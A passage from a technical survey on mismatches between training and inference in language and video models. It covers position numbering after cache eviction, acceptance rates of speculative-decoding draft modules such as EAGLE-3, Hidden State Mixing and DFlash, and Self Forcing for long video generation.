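They also reintroduced each mismatch separately. Masking some of the earlier text lowered accuracy gradually, while making later tokens visible lowered it sharply. With all later tokens visible, accuracy fell to the level of classical SFT, even though the model still had the complete earlier text and a loss confined to one block. Hiding later tokens therefore seems to account for most of the gain.

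Exposure bias is the one mismatch left in Blockwise SFT. The complete earlier text in training comes from a reference answer, so the method is teacher forcing at the level of blocks.

### The index of a new token after eviction

Once a cache has lost some of its entries, the software must choose how to number the next token. In an example from Xiao and colleagues, the cache holds tokens 0, 1, 2, 3, 6, 7 and 8 of a text. Tokens 0 to 3 are the sinks, 4 and 5 have been dropped, and token 9 is next.

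| | Sinks | Recent tokens | New token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbering by place in the text | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 6, 7, 8 | 9 |
| Numbering by place in the cache | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 4, 5, 6 | 7 |

StreamingLLM uses the numbering in the second row. In both rows, the distances among the recent tokens are the same and the new token is 1 away from its neighbour. Only the distances to the sinks differ, with the nearest sink 6 away in the first row and 4 away in the second. After a million evictions, the first numbering would put the sinks a million positions away, far beyond any distance in training, while the second keeps every distance within the size of the cache.

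StreamingLLM stores its keys unrotated, the solution Li describes for dynamic scaling, so it can renumber them at every step. Software can also correct keys it has already rotated, as the video method in *HERMES* (2026) does after pruning its cache. If a token moves from index 6 to index 4, rotating each pair of numbers in its key back by $2\theta$ gives exactly the key it would have had at index 4.

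Pang and colleagues note that StreamingLLM's numbering shifts the recent tokens but not the sinks, which changes the distance between them. A uniform shift would leave a rotary model's output unchanged. The changed distance probably does little harm, since a sink mainly absorbs spare attention weight, and line breaks worked almost as well as real words as sinks.

The choice of numbering made a large difference in a video test. In *StreamingVLM*, Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model to commentate on sports, using 24-second clips with ordinary consecutive numbering. They ran it on 20 whole games, averaging over two hours, with a cache that kept sink tokens, recent text and the last 16 seconds of video. GPT-5 compared its commentary with GPT-4o mini's. The model won 66% of comparisons with numbering inside the cache, but 25% with the original numbering. The original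 numbering's win rate rose to 63% when they cut the games into 100-second pieces, which kept the indices small, so it had failed because of the length of the stream.

Under ReKV, a cache-management rule from another method, the same model won no comparisons and often produced no output. Fine-tuning had fitted it closely to one arrangement of the context.

*FlowNar* (Zhong, Martin and colleagues, 2026) also handles live video but numbers tokens the opposite way. Its model writes a short narration each time a step in the video is complete. After each narration, the software deletes the frames from the cache, keeps the narration, and adds memory tokens that summarise the frames so far. New tokens continue from a running counter, as if the deleted frames were still there.

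The reason lies in how FlowNar trains. Each training sequence contains several segments in a row with all their frames, and a mask stops later segments from attending to the old frames. The masked frames still take up indices. Suppose the first segment has four frame tokens (0 to 3) and a two-token narration (4 and 5), and the second has a memory token (6), three frame tokens (7 to 9) and a narration (10 and 11). When the third segment starts, the two narrations are all that is left in the cache:

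| Numbering | First narration | Second narration | New token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 4, 5 | 10, 11 | 12 |
| FlowNar's running counter | 4, 5 | 10, 11 | 12 |
| StreamingLLM's rule | 0, 1 | 2, 3 | 4 |
| Counting the cached entries without renumbering them | 4, 5 | 10, 11 | 4 |

StreamingLLM's rule would put the new token 3 places after the first narration instead of 7, a gap that was always filled with frames in training. The last row resembles the error Zhong and colleagues warn against, restarting the numbering after the deletion. It puts the new token before text it should follow, which makes some distances negative, and a causal model never trains on negative distances.

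A new token should get the position index it would have had in training with the same tokens visible. Llama 2 was trained on unbroken sequences, with no gaps between visible tokens, so StreamingLLM closes the gap. FlowNar was trained with gaps, so it keeps them. The segmented model of Shang and colleagues numbers its 512 prefix entries from 0 and the current segment from 512, as it did in training.

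On long streams, the running counter can place narrations much farther back than in a typical training video. In Ego4D, the largest of FlowNar's datasets, an average segment takes up about 120 indices and an average training video about 6,500. FlowNar keeps every narration, so after 10,000 frames the first one is about 136,000 positions back. A variant, FlowNar-C, keeps only the last ten narrations, which are rarely more than about 1,200 positions back, however high the counter goes.

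Deleting the frames did help in use. Zhong and colleagues scored narrations with CIDEr, which measures overlap with human descriptions, while the model worked from its own earlier narrations:

| Earlier frames available to the model | CIDEr |
|---|---|
| All of them | 28.0 |
| None | 30.4 |
| Summary in memory tokens | 35.6 |

When Zhong and colleagues supplied the correct earlier narrations instead, perplexity was almost the same with all frames (2.118) as with none (2.122). They attribute the difference from the earlier result to error propagation, since old frames next to a wrong narration can mislead the model further. None of these comparisons changes the numbering, so they do not show how much the running counter contributes.

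## Draft modules: acceptance rates measured position by position

Draft modules usually work from a cache that differs somewhat from the one they saw in training. The larger model's check of their proposals gives a separate acceptance rate for each position in the draft, which also measures the harm from this mismatch.

### How the large model checks a draft

A language model has to read all its parameters from memory to produce one token, and when a server handles few requests at once, this reading takes most of the time. Speculative decoding can produce several tokens per read. The draft module proposes, say, seven next tokens. The large model then processes all of them in a single pass, as it does with a whole sentence in training, and computes its own next-token distribution at each proposed position.

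The software then goes through the proposals from left to right, following the rule described in *Teaching Diffusion to Speculate Left-to-Right* (Whalen, Ito and Sakamoto, 2026). If the module gave its proposed token a probability of $q$ and the large model gives it $p$, the software accepts the token with probability $\min(1, p/q)$. At the first rejection, it discards the rest of the draft and draws a replacement for the rejected token from a distribution proportional to $\max(0, p-q)$. If it accepts every proposal, the same pass supplies one more token.

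Suppose that after *Paris* the large model gives *is* a probability of 0.9 and *was* 0.1, while the module gives them 0.6 and 0.4. The module proposes *is* 60% of the time, and the software always accepts it. It proposes *was* 40% of the time, and the software accepts a quarter of these proposals, or 10% of the total. The software rejects the remaining 30% and replaces them with *is*, the only token to which the large model gives a higher probability than the module does. The output is then *is* 90% of the time and *was* 10%, which matches the large model's distribution. The acceptance rate is 70%, which is the overlap of the two distributions: 0.6 for *is* plus 0.1 for *was*. With greedy decoding, the software accepts a proposal only if it is the large model's top choice.

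A poorly trained draft module therefore reduces speed but not output quality. Every pass yields at least one token, so at worst generation takes as long as it would without the module, plus the time spent drafting. Wu (2026) notes in *Ceiling-Clipped Acceptance Histograms Indicate Stranded Speed-up in Block-Diffusion Speculative Decoding* that in practice greedy output can differ slightly between runs, because rounding can flip a near-tie between two tokens.

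Acceptance rates are also a cleaner measurement than the excess accumulated error, which relied on an expert model to evaluate text it would never have written. For acceptance rates, the large model is the standard by definition. The rate at position $i$ counts only drafts whose earlier tokens were all accepted, and under greedy decoding those are the tokens the large model would have chosen. The context therefore contains no wrong tokens, so exposure bias in the usual sense cannot lower these rates. A fall must come from the module's internal states or from the difficulty of predicting further ahead with a small network.

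### From acceptance rates to accepted length

The acceptance length is the average number of tokens that each pass of the large model produces, including the replacement or free token at the end. If $a_i$ is the acceptance rate at position $i$ and the draft has $K$ tokens, then

$$\text{acceptance length} = 1 + a_1 + a_1a_2 + \dots + a_1a_2\cdots a_K$$

In *Improving Tail-Augmented Speculative Drafting with Hidden State Mixing and Gradient Detach* (2026), Galron, Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues measured the acceptance rate at each draft position for the draft module that DeepSeek released with its language model DeepSeek-V4-Pro. They used greedy decoding on a benchmark that draws on 18 public datasets.

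| Draft position | Acceptance rate | Chance that the draft survives this far | Acceptance length by the formula | Measured length for drafts that stop here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 84% | 1.84 | 1.87 |
| 2 | 63% | 53% | 2.37 | 2.42 |
| 3 | 45% | 24% | 2.61 | 2.66 |
| 4 | 35% | 8% | 2.69 | 2.74 |
| 5 | 30% | 2.5% | 2.72 | 2.76 |
| 6 | 27% | 0.7% | 2.72 | 2.76 |
| 7 | 25% | 0.2% | 2.72 | 2.77 |

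The formula slightly underestimates the measured acceptance length, probably because the measured lengths weight every request equally while the rates pool all tokens. The last four proposals add only about 0.12 tokens per pass. If the rate had stayed at 84% at every position, the acceptance length would have been 4.7.

Galron and colleagues caution that this drop could have several causes. DeepSeek pretrained the module with a single drafting step, so it had never run on its own output. The cached states also differ between training and drafting. Finally, the fifth token ahead may simply be harder for a small module to predict than the first.

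Two comparisons suggest that the difficulty of predicting later tokens explains the smaller part of the drop. The module of NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra has an acceptance rate of 82% at position 1 and 76% at position 7. Galron and colleagues retrained DeepSeek's own module without changing the large model. Its acceptance rate was then 83% at position 1 and 74% at position 7, and its acceptance length rose from 2.77 to 4.20. Retraining did not make the module bigger or the task easier, so most of the original drop came from how DeepSeek had trained it. However, the retraining changed several things at once, including the number of drafting steps, the loss and the training text.

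Acceptance rates at later positions also overstate the module's accuracy, because they count only drafts whose earlier tokens were all accepted, and those drafts tend to come from easy text. For one retrained Nemotron model, the rate rises from 74% at position 3 to 77% at position 7, although tokens further ahead are very unlikely to be easier to predict.

### States of one depth in training, several depths in use

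DeepSeek's module uses multi-token prediction (MTP). It takes the large model's hidden state for a token (the vector its last layers output) and the embedding, or input vector, of the next token. Suppose the large model has processed *Paris* and chosen *is*. The module combines the state for *Paris* with the embedding of *is* and predicts *in*. The next proposal requires a state that reflects *is*, but the large model has not processed *is* yet. The module therefore combines its own last output with the embedding of *in* and predicts *France*.

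Training a separate module for each drafting step and then reusing one of them repeatedly creates a mismatch. Galron and colleagues pretrained a language model with two drafting steps, once with separate modules and once with one shared module. At inference, the version with separate modules ran the first module once and then repeated the second. Its acceptance rate was 81% at position 1, 52% at position 3 and 14% at position 6. With the shared module, the rates at the same positions were 86%, 80% and 75%.

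Sharing leaves a less visible mismatch in the module's key-value cache. Let $h^0_j$ be the large model's state for token $j$, and $h^r_j$ the module's output after $r$ drafting steps from that token. Suppose the large model has processed tokens 0 to 3. The module then attends to entries that come from these states:

| Drafting step | Ordinary training | Drafting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $h^0_0, h^0_1, h^0_2, h^0_3$ | $h^0_0, h^0_1, h^0_2, h^0_3$ |
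| 2 | $h^1_0, h^1_1, h^1_2, h^1_3$ | $h^0_0, h^0_1, h^0_2, h^0_3, h^1_3$ |
| 3 | $h^2_0, h^2_1, h^2_2, h^2_3$ | $h^0_0, h^0_1, h^0_2, h^0_3, h^1_3, h^2_3$ |

In ordinary training, a whole sentence goes through each step together, so all the entries at one step have the same depth. In drafting, the large model's states stay in the cache and the module's own outputs are added after them. Training and drafting therefore match only at step 1. From step 2 on, the module processes a mixture of the two kinds of state, which never occurred in training.

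An earlier design, EAGLE, tried to make the difference harmless by adding a loss that pulled the module's output towards the large model's true state for the same position. This keeps the tail closer to what the large model would have produced, but the module still never trains on a mixed cache.

### EAGLE-3 simulates drafting

EAGLE-3 drops the matching loss and reproduces drafting during training, a procedure called training-time test. According to Galron and colleagues, training starts a draft from every position in the sequence and feeds the module's outputs back into it for several steps. Each draft attends to the large model's states up to its starting point and to its own states after that. The cache at each step then matches the right-hand column of the table.

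The method takes a lot of compute and memory because drafts from different starting points cannot share the states of their drafted tokens. With $N$ starting points, each round adds $N$ new states, so round $d$ has $N$ queries and $dN$ keys. For 8,192 tokens, a full mask at round eight would have over 500 million entries, nearly all of which only stop drafts from attending to one another. Training must also store each round's activations to compute the gradient.

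Simulation helps mainly at the positions it covers. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the large model and four simulated steps, acceptance rates fell after position 4. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026) found in *When Hidden States Drift* that the acceptance rate of an EAGLE-3 module for Qwen3-8B fell from 64% at position 1 to 47% at position 7.

### Hidden State Mixing

Galron and colleagues propose a cheaper method, Hidden State Mixing, that makes the module tolerate mixed caches without imitating any particular one. It depends on the fact that several states predict the same token. For *France*, there are three with two drafting steps:

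- the large model's state for *in*;
- the module's output after one step from *is*;
- the module's output after two steps from *Paris*.

All three states occupy the same position in the sequence and pair with the same next embedding, so training can swap one for another without changing anything else. Before each drafting step, the method randomly picks one of the available states for each position. The number of keys stays at $N$, and inference is unchanged.

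The mixture is not much like a real draft. At step 5, uniform choice takes only one state in five from the large model, whereas in a real draft after 8,000 tokens, all but four entries come from it. Galron and colleagues interpret the method as structured noise, because the swapped state differs from the original by the kind of error the module makes. This resembles the Gaussian noise that improved image generators in *RAE-AR*. They also tried a sparser version that begins with the large model's states and replaces a shrinking share of them at each step. This version is closer to real drafting but did no better, with an acceptance length of 4.20 compared with 4.22 for the uniform mixture.

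The acceptance lengths below are for EAGLE-3 modules with four training steps and drafts of seven tokens.

| Large model | Ordinary training | Simulated drafting | Hidden State Mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 2.95 | 3.58 | 3.51 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.07 | 3.43 | 3.37 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 2.27 | 2.82 | 3.20 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | – | 2.26 | 2.22 |
| Qwen3-235B | – | 2.94 | 2.88 |

Mixing comes within 2% of simulation on four of the models and clearly beats it on the fifth. It does worse in some settings, such as Llama with random sampling instead of greedy decoding, where it reached 2.41 and simulation reached 2.75. Galron and colleagues chose each run's best checkpoint by its score on the same benchmark, so all the scores are slightly inflated.

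Mixing reduces memory use much more than it changes acceptance. For Qwen3-8B with four steps, simulation used 70.3 GiB per GPU and mixing used 36.3 GiB. With eight steps, simulation used 197.2 GiB and mixing used 43.9 GiB.

The gain on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, from 2.77 to 4.20, belongs to the whole retraining recipe. Galron and colleagues isolated the effect of mixing on another model, Nemotron 3 Super. They kept training its module to match the large model's probabilities, with and without mixing, for 10,000 iterations:

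| Module | Position 1 | Position 4 | Position 7 | Acceptance length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 81% | 59% | 41% | 3.45 |
| Further training | 82% | 65% | 61% | 3.83 |
| Further training with mixing | 82% | 75% | 72% | 4.22 |

Mixing accounts for about half of the improvement and has no effect at position 1, where training and drafting already use the same states. This is what one would expect if the mixed cache had been hurting performance. The improvement also held on text longer than the training sequences, which were at most 8,000 tokens. At 32,000 tokens, the fully retrained module reached 4.64, against 3.56 for the released one.

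Mixing also needs enough drafting steps in training. The acceptance rate at position 7 was 47% with two steps and 71% with seven, though each training iteration took 45% longer with seven.

### Gradient detach

The other method from Galron and colleagues, Hidden State Gradient Detach, is a regulariser that changes only the backward pass. In ordinary training, the loss on the third proposal sends a gradient back through the second and first outputs, which pushes these early outputs to be useful for later proposals as well as their own. The method blocks that path with 30% probability at each step, and does the same for the path into the token embeddings. The module still computes the same values, so the mismatch in the cache remains.

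Galron and colleagues pretrained four versions of a model together with its module, fine-tuned them, and measured drafts of eleven tokens:

| Training | Position 1 | Position 4 | Position 7 | Position 11 | Acceptance length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, shared module | 86.3% | 84.2% | 79.5% | 68.2% | 5.19 |
| Gradient detach | 87.1% | 85.6% | 77.4% | 66.1% | 5.24 |
| Hidden State Mixing | 86.1% | 84.8% | 85.9% | 83.2% | 5.57 |
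| Both | 86.1% | 84.4% | 84.5% | 78.7% | 5.47 |

The regulariser raises acceptance slightly over the first four positions and lowers it at the end, while mixing lowers it slightly at the start and raises it by 15 points at position 11. Schmidt saw remedies for exposure bias as regularisers, but here mixing has a different effect from the regulariser.

Training the module jointly can also change the large model, and the guarantee of exact output does not cover that change. Before fine-tuning, the average over 17 benchmark scores was 69.4 with ordinary joint training, 69.3 with mixing and 69.8 with gradient detach, so neither mixing nor gradient detach appears to have harmed the large model.

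### GrowMTP replays recorded drafts

In reinforcement learning, a language model writes many answers, receives a score for each and adjusts its parameters. Writing the answers takes most of the time. He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GrowMTP*, train a draft module during such a run from the drafts it has already made. (They are not the group that measured self-recovery.)

Teacher forcing on finished answers would be the simplest way to train the module, but its bias grows with depth. A finished answer contains a replacement wherever the large model rejected a draft token, so the training state at position $k$ matches the state in the actual draft only if none of the previous $k-1$ proposals was rejected. At DeepSeek's rates, that would be true of 84% of drafts at position 2, 24% at position 4 and under 1% at position 7.

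GrowMTP records three things during generation: the module's proposals, the large model's distribution at each position, and the point of the first rejection. It then feeds the proposals back through the module in their original order and compares each output with the recorded distribution. The loss rewards the expected length of the accepted run:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sum_{l=1}^{\min(j,K)} \prod_{i=1}^{l} \alpha_i$$

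Here $\alpha_i$ is the overlap of the two distributions at position $i$, and $j$ is the position of the first rejection. The sum is the formula for acceptance length without the free token, cut off at $j$. It gives early positions more weight, as it should, because a draft token is used only if all earlier ones are accepted. At DeepSeek's original acceptance rates, one extra percentage point at position 1 adds about 300 times as much to the acceptance length as one at position 7.

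Because the loss stops at the first rejection, the large model accepted every token left in the training context, so the finished answer contains those tokens too. The record mainly adds where each draft began, and so which states came from the large model and which from the module, and where the useful part of the draft ended.

He and colleagues started with a randomly initialised draft module for Qwen3-4B, which comes without one. Over 500 steps of reinforcement learning on maths problems, the module's acceptance length grew from 1.00 to 2.91, out of a possible 6. The model generated answers 2.13 times as fast, and whole training steps ran 1.60 times as fast, including the time spent on the module. For MiMo-7B, whose existing module was trained to draft one token, extending drafts to five tokens raised the acceptance length from 1.65 to 4.0. These gains come from the method as a whole,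 and part of the advantage over general-purpose modules arises because the module only has to fit one narrow kind of text. Modules trained on maths or code did better in their own domain.

*SpecBlock* (2026) applies a similar cut-off to a module that proposes several tokens per call and then continues from its own states. Training drops the loss after the first wrong token. It also starts each new block from a random position in the previous one, because a draft may continue from any position. The module was 8% to 13% faster than EAGLE-3 on average.

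### Reusing the large model's cached keys and values

Liu and colleagues doubt that the mismatch is the whole problem, since EAGLE-3's acceptance rates decline even though its training simulates drafting. They suspect that the hidden state lacks information the module needs. When the large model processes *is*, its attention gathers information for predicting *in*, and *Paris* may get a weight close to zero. The module then has to propose *France* from a state that contains little about *Paris*. The large model's key-value cache still holds a separate entry for *Paris*, which a module with access to the cache could look up.

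The argument is weaker than it looks because the module's own cache also has an entry for *Paris*, made from the large model's state for that token. The module does lack the keys and values from the large model's inner layers.

Liu and colleagues built the KVShot test to compare draft modules for Qwen3-8B that receive hidden states, cached keys and values, or both. All of the modules are trained with EAGLE-3's simulation of drafting.

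| What the module receives | Layers in the module | Position 1 | Position 4 | Position 7 | Acceptance length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the large model | 1 | 23.7% | 23.7% | 23.6% | 1.31 |
| Keys and values | 1 | 49.4% | 38.1% | 35.3% | 1.84 |
| Keys and values | 2 | 59.4% | 49.7% | 46.3% | 2.23 |
| Keys and values | 4 | 61.4% | 52.7% | 49.5% | 2.34 |
| Hidden states (EAGLE-3) | 1 | 63.8% | 51.1% | 46.9% | 2.37 |
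| Both, from random weights | 1 | 65.0% | 52.7% | 49.0% | 2.44 |
| Both, from a trained EAGLE-3 module | 1 | 66.5% | 55.3% | 51.4% | 2.54 |

A one-layer module that reuses only the large model's keys and values falls well short of EAGLE-3. To use them, it has to produce queries that resemble the large model's own. The large model's queries come out of dozens of layers, but a single layer can only form queries directly from token embeddings. Adding a second layer helps most. With four layers, reuse overtakes EAGLE-3 from position 3 on, as Liu and colleagues predicted, but it remains behind at position 1, and four layers take much longer to run. A flat curve doesn't necessarily mean a module is good, since the module in the first row, which gets no information from the large model, stays flat at later positions only because its acceptance rate is already very low.

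The module with both inputs does better at every position, but 2.54 overstates the benefit because that module started from an already trained EAGLE-3 module and so had more training. Starting from random weights gave 2.44. In a larger test, with four times the data and a tree of up to 60 candidate tokens per pass, both designs started from the same trained module. The acceptance length was 5.01 with hidden states only and 5.04 with both inputs, but the extra attention made drafting 5% to 10% slower, so using both gave no practical gain.

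Liu and colleagues give two further reasons for the weak result. First, the module's own key and value matrices get very little training, because most keys and values are copied from the large model and at most seven tokens per draft pass through those matrices. Multiplying their gradient by 50 barely helped. Second, a learned gate sets how much the cached keys and values contribute when the module combines its two inputs. The gate's average value fell from 0.5 to 0.02 early in training, when the new branch produced mostly noise, and recovered only to 0.10. A nearly closed gate also blocks most of the gradient the branch needs to improve.

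Galron and colleagues' results are evidence against a fixed limit in the hidden state. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an EAGLE-3 module trained with mixing kept its acceptance rates almost level up to position 7 using hidden states alone. The decline that Liu and colleagues observed may therefore come more from training than from what the states contain, though the two groups used different large models for that comparison.

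### Filling a whole block at once

A module can avoid the growing tail by proposing all its tokens at once. *DFlash* (Chen, Liang and Liu, 2026) does this with a module based on diffusion language models, which fill in masked tokens. The module receives the last token that the large model settled, followed by 15 masks, and fills all the masks in one pass. A learned matrix produces the module's context by merging hidden states from five layers of the large model into one vector per token, and every layer of the module computes keys and values from these vectors. Since the module never runs on its own output, every state in the context comes from the large model, during both training and inference.

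Drafting the whole block in one pass also leaves time for a deeper module. DFlash's five layers drafted 16 tokens in less time than EAGLE-3's single layer took to draft eight. On Qwen3 models with greedy decoding, generation with DFlash was 4.9 times as fast as without drafting, and 2.4 times as fast as with EAGLE-3 at the same number of candidates.

Most of this advantage comes from speed, not from better proposals. Chen and colleagues compared five-layer modules that proposed eight tokens on school maths problems. A module that received the same context as the block version but drafted token by token had a longer acceptance length, 4.8 against 4.2, but it made generation only 2.4 times as fast, against 3.3 times for the block version. The block version lost accuracy despite having no tail, presumably because it fills each position without knowing which tokens it is putting in the others.

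### Random anchors

Ordinary training for block diffusion divides each answer into fixed blocks, starting at tokens 0, 16, 32 and so on, and masks random tokens inside them. A draft, however, can start at any position, because it begins where the last check stopped. It also always has one settled token followed only by masks.

DFlash reproduces this arrangement. For each training sequence of up to about 3,000 tokens, it picks 512 tokens at random as anchors. Each anchor stays visible, and the module has to fill in the 15 masked tokens after it. An attention mask keeps these 16-token blocks from attending to one another, and each block can attend only to the large model's states for the text before it. DFlash picks new random anchors each epoch, so the module gets new starting points in the same text.

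On 500 competition maths problems, random anchors raised the acceptance length of a three-layer module from 4.94 to 5.64 and the speed-up from 4.13 to 4.69. Chen and colleagues attribute the gains to both the match with actual drafting and the greater variety of training examples, but the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

Ordinary training also gives every position in a block equal weight in the loss, although only the draft tokens before the first error are useful. Whalen and colleagues trained a DFlash module with equal weights for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and found that, on average, 46.9% of the proposed tokens that matched the large model's choice were discarded because an earlier token in the block was wrong. DFlash's original loss gives later positions less weight, so that the last of the 15 counts about 14% as much as the first. Whalen and colleagues added a term for the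 first wrong token in each block and another for the length of the accepted run. Together with the weighting, these terms raised the average accepted length by 21% to 44% over equal weights on four large models.

### Blocks longer than in training

Chen and colleagues also trained modules with blocks of 8 and 16 tokens and ran each at both sizes. The figures are acceptance lengths.

| Trained block | Block in use | Competition maths | Programming | Chat |
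|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 16 | 6.33 | 5.29 | 3.50 |
| 16 | 8 | 5.09 | 4.44 | 3.18 |
| 8 | 8 | 5.21 | 4.61 | 3.29 |
| 8 | 16 | 5.02 | 4.28 | 3.09 |

A module trained on 16 tokens does nearly as well at 8 as one trained for 8. But running the 8-token module at 16 lowers its acceptance length on all three tests, even though it proposes more tokens. If its first seven proposals had stayed the same, the eight extra ones could hardly have lowered the average, even if they were all wrong, so the early proposals must have become worse.

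This can happen because attention inside the block runs in both directions. The first mask attends to all the later ones, so adding eight more spreads its attention over positions that never occurred in training. A module that drafts token by token also does badly beyond its trained depth, as the Nemotron rates with two training steps illustrate, but its later steps cannot affect the earlier ones.

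Wu measured the same failure at larger block sizes by running modules trained on 16-token blocks with 24-token blocks, without further training. DFlare is a stronger method related to DFlash.

| Module and large model | Acceptance length at 16 | Acceptance length at 24 | Change in speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| DFlare, Qwen3-8B | 7.48 | 7.28 | −3% |
| DFlash, Qwen3-8B | 6.54 | 6.27 | −4% |
| DFlare, Qwen3-4B | 7.54 | 3.45 | −51% |
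| DFlash, Qwen3-4B | 6.55 | 4.43 | −30% |

Training never covered offsets 16 to 23 within the block, so poor proposals there are unsurprising. Wu attributes the falling averages to a shift in the proposals at early positions. The damage is slight for the 8-billion-parameter model's modules and severe for the smaller model's, and it is not clear why. In every case, the share of drafts accepted in full dropped almost to zero.

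Before the change, a longer block looked attractive because the large model accepted a high share of whole blocks on some tasks, and those drafts ended only because the module ran out of positions. Wu's remedy is to continue training at 24 tokens on about 30,000 prompts, which is 1.2% of the number used to train the original DFlare modules and 3.8% of the number used for the DFlash ones. This raised the acceptance length by a median of 0.8 tokens on the three benchmarks where full blocks were most common. Across the benchmarks, training on the same prompts added 0.26 to 1.02 tokens at the new block size but 0.05 to 0.21 at the old one, so the gain came mostly from matching the block size and not from the extra training. Changing how strongly training weighted the new offsets made little difference.

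The share of fully accepted blocks predicted the gain well for the four Qwen3 modules (rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.97) but less reliably for other model families. Extending the block again, from 24 to 32 tokens, made no clear difference in 13 of 14 comparisons.

The acceptance length of DFlash modules also depends on how much text comes before the block. Chen and colleagues trained a module for Qwen3.5-27B on contexts of up to 4,000 tokens. On questions about several documents, its acceptance length was 4.91 at 4,000 tokens and 3.61 at 16,000. Fine-tuning on 1,600 longer examples raised the acceptance length at 16,000 tokens to 6.05, so the large model's states were still informative at that length and the earlier drop came only from the module's lack of training on them.

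## Long rollouts in video generators

Unlike a draft module, whose output a larger model checks every few tokens, a video generator runs on its own output unchecked, so a flawed frame stays in the context of every later frame that draws on it. Over minutes of video, colours shift, textures blur and motion slows or stops. Researchers call this decline drift.

### Generating a chunk and writing it to the cache

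Most current video generators are diffusion models, which learn to remove noise. Training mixes a frame $x$ with random Gaussian noise $\epsilon$,

$$x_t = \alpha_t x + \sigma_t \epsilon$$

where the noise level $t$ runs from 0 (clean) to 1,000 (pure noise), and the network learns to recover the original. To generate a frame, the software starts from pure noise, has the network estimate the clean frame, adds back a smaller amount of noise and repeats. A standard video model does this for the whole clip at once, with attention running both forwards and backwards in time, so no frame is ready until all of them are. An autoregressive video diffusion model finishes one short chunk before it starts the next.

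The experiments below mostly start from Wan2.1, an open text-to-video model with 1.3 billion parameters that generates 5-second clips. An encoder compresses the 81 frames of a clip into 21 latent frames. The first latent frame holds a single image, and each of the others covers four. A chunk is usually three latent frames, which makes seven chunks per clip. Each chunk goes through a cycle that NVIDIA's *Autoregressive Video Gen* describes:

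1. The model denoises the chunk in a few passes, often four. Every pass attends to the same cached keys and values of earlier chunks.
2. The software discards the chunk's own keys and values from these passes, because they change with the noise level.
3. Once the chunk is clean, the software adds its keys and values to the cache. In the models below, this takes one more pass at noise level 0, the writing pass.
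4. If the cache is full, the software evicts the oldest chunk, sometimes keeping the opening one as an attention sink.

### Real, noisy and self-generated context

Under teacher forcing, the model learns to denoise each chunk with clean, real earlier frames as context. *Diffusion Forcing* (Chen, Marti Monso et al., 2024) instead gives every frame in a training video its own random noise level and passes these levels to the network, so the model learns how much to rely on a context frame at each noise level. During generation, labeling the model's own frames as slightly noisy can make it rely on them a little less.

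Small recurrent networks trained with Diffusion Forcing on Minecraft and maze videos stayed stable for 1,000 frames, far beyond the training length, while the same networks trained with teacher forcing quickly diverged. The evidence for this is sample videos, but Chen and colleagues measured a related ability on a robot-arm task. When they disturbed or covered the camera and labelled those images as noisy, the success rate fell only from 80% to 76%, while a model that had to treat every image as clean succeeded 48% of the time.

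In a long rollout, unlike in that test, the software doesn't know which images are bad, so the label is a guess. *Deep Forcing* (Yi, Jang et al., 2025) also points out that random noise differs from the errors a generator makes. Diffusion Forcing covers clean context in principle, but only rarely in practice. If "nearly clean" means a noise level in the lowest tenth, all six chunks before the last one are nearly clean in only one training example in a million.

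*Self Forcing* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) removed the difference in context between training and inference by having the model generate each training video from its own earlier chunks, with the same cache as at inference.

### The Self Forcing loop

A self-generated context has no correct continuation to serve as a target, the problem that scheduled sampling leaves unsolved. Huang and colleagues therefore score the whole generated video against the distribution of real videos. Each training step works as follows:

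1. The software empties the cache and draws a random number $s$ from 1 to 4.
2. For each chunk, the model denoises from pure noise but stops at step $s$ and keeps that estimate as the finished chunk. Only this last pass records gradients.
3. The writing pass adds the chunk to the cache without recording gradients, and the next chunk begins.
4. After the last chunk, the loss on the complete video updates the model.

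Drawing $s$ at random trains all four denoising steps while storing only one pass per chunk for the gradient.

The main loss is distribution matching distillation (DMD). It uses the score of a distribution, the gradient of its log-probability, which gives the direction in which a sample becomes more probable. A frozen 14-billion-parameter version of Wan2.1 estimates the score of real videos, and a smaller network, which keeps training on the generator's latest output, estimates the score of generated ones. The gradient is

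$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(s_{\text{real}}(\hat x_t) - s_{\text{fake}}(\hat x_t)\big)\,\frac{\partial \hat x}{\partial \theta}\Big]$$

where $\hat x$ is the generated video and $\hat x_t$ the same video with noise added. For example, suppose the generator produces single numbers from a bell curve centred on 1, while real numbers centre on 0, both with variance 1. Ignoring the added noise, the real score at $x$ is $-x$ and the fake score is $-(x-1)$. Their difference is −1 everywhere, so training pushes every output down until the two curves coincide. The loss needs text prompts but no real videos.

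Generating during training adds less time for video generators than for language models, because the model processes the many tokens in a video chunk together. A Self Forcing step therefore takes about as long as a step of the parallel methods. Training took about 1.5 hours on 64 GPUs.

Huang and colleagues compared the regimes on 5-second videos using VBench, which combines 16 automatic scores. They generated the videos either in chunks of three latent frames or one latent frame at a time.

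| Training context and loss | Denoising steps | Chunks of three | One frame at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real frames, ordinary loss | 50 | 83.58 | 80.34 |
| Noisy frames, ordinary loss | 50 | 82.95 | 77.24 |
| Real frames, DMD | 4 | 82.32 | 78.12 |
| Noisy frames, DMD | 4 | 82.76 | 80.56 |
| Self-generated frames, DMD | 4 | 84.31 | 84.26 |

Generating single frames instead of chunks triples the number of times the model continues its own output. The other four models then score 2.2 to 5.7 points lower, while Self Forcing loses 0.05. The models in the last three rows use the same loss and number of steps, so the difference between them comes from the training context. This is good evidence that exposure bias hurt the other models within the trained length. Self Forcing also matched the original Wan2.1, which scored 84.26, and delivered its first frames after 0.69 seconds, compared with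 103 seconds for Wan2.1.

For longer videos, the cache has to drop old chunks. When Huang and colleagues simply evicted the oldest chunk, the video flickered badly. They attribute this to the first latent frame, which encodes a single image and was always visible in training. They then hid the first chunk from the last one during training, which reduced the flicker and kept generation at 16.1 frames per second, compared with 4.6 when recomputing the cache. They acknowledge that quality still declines in videos much longer than the training clips.

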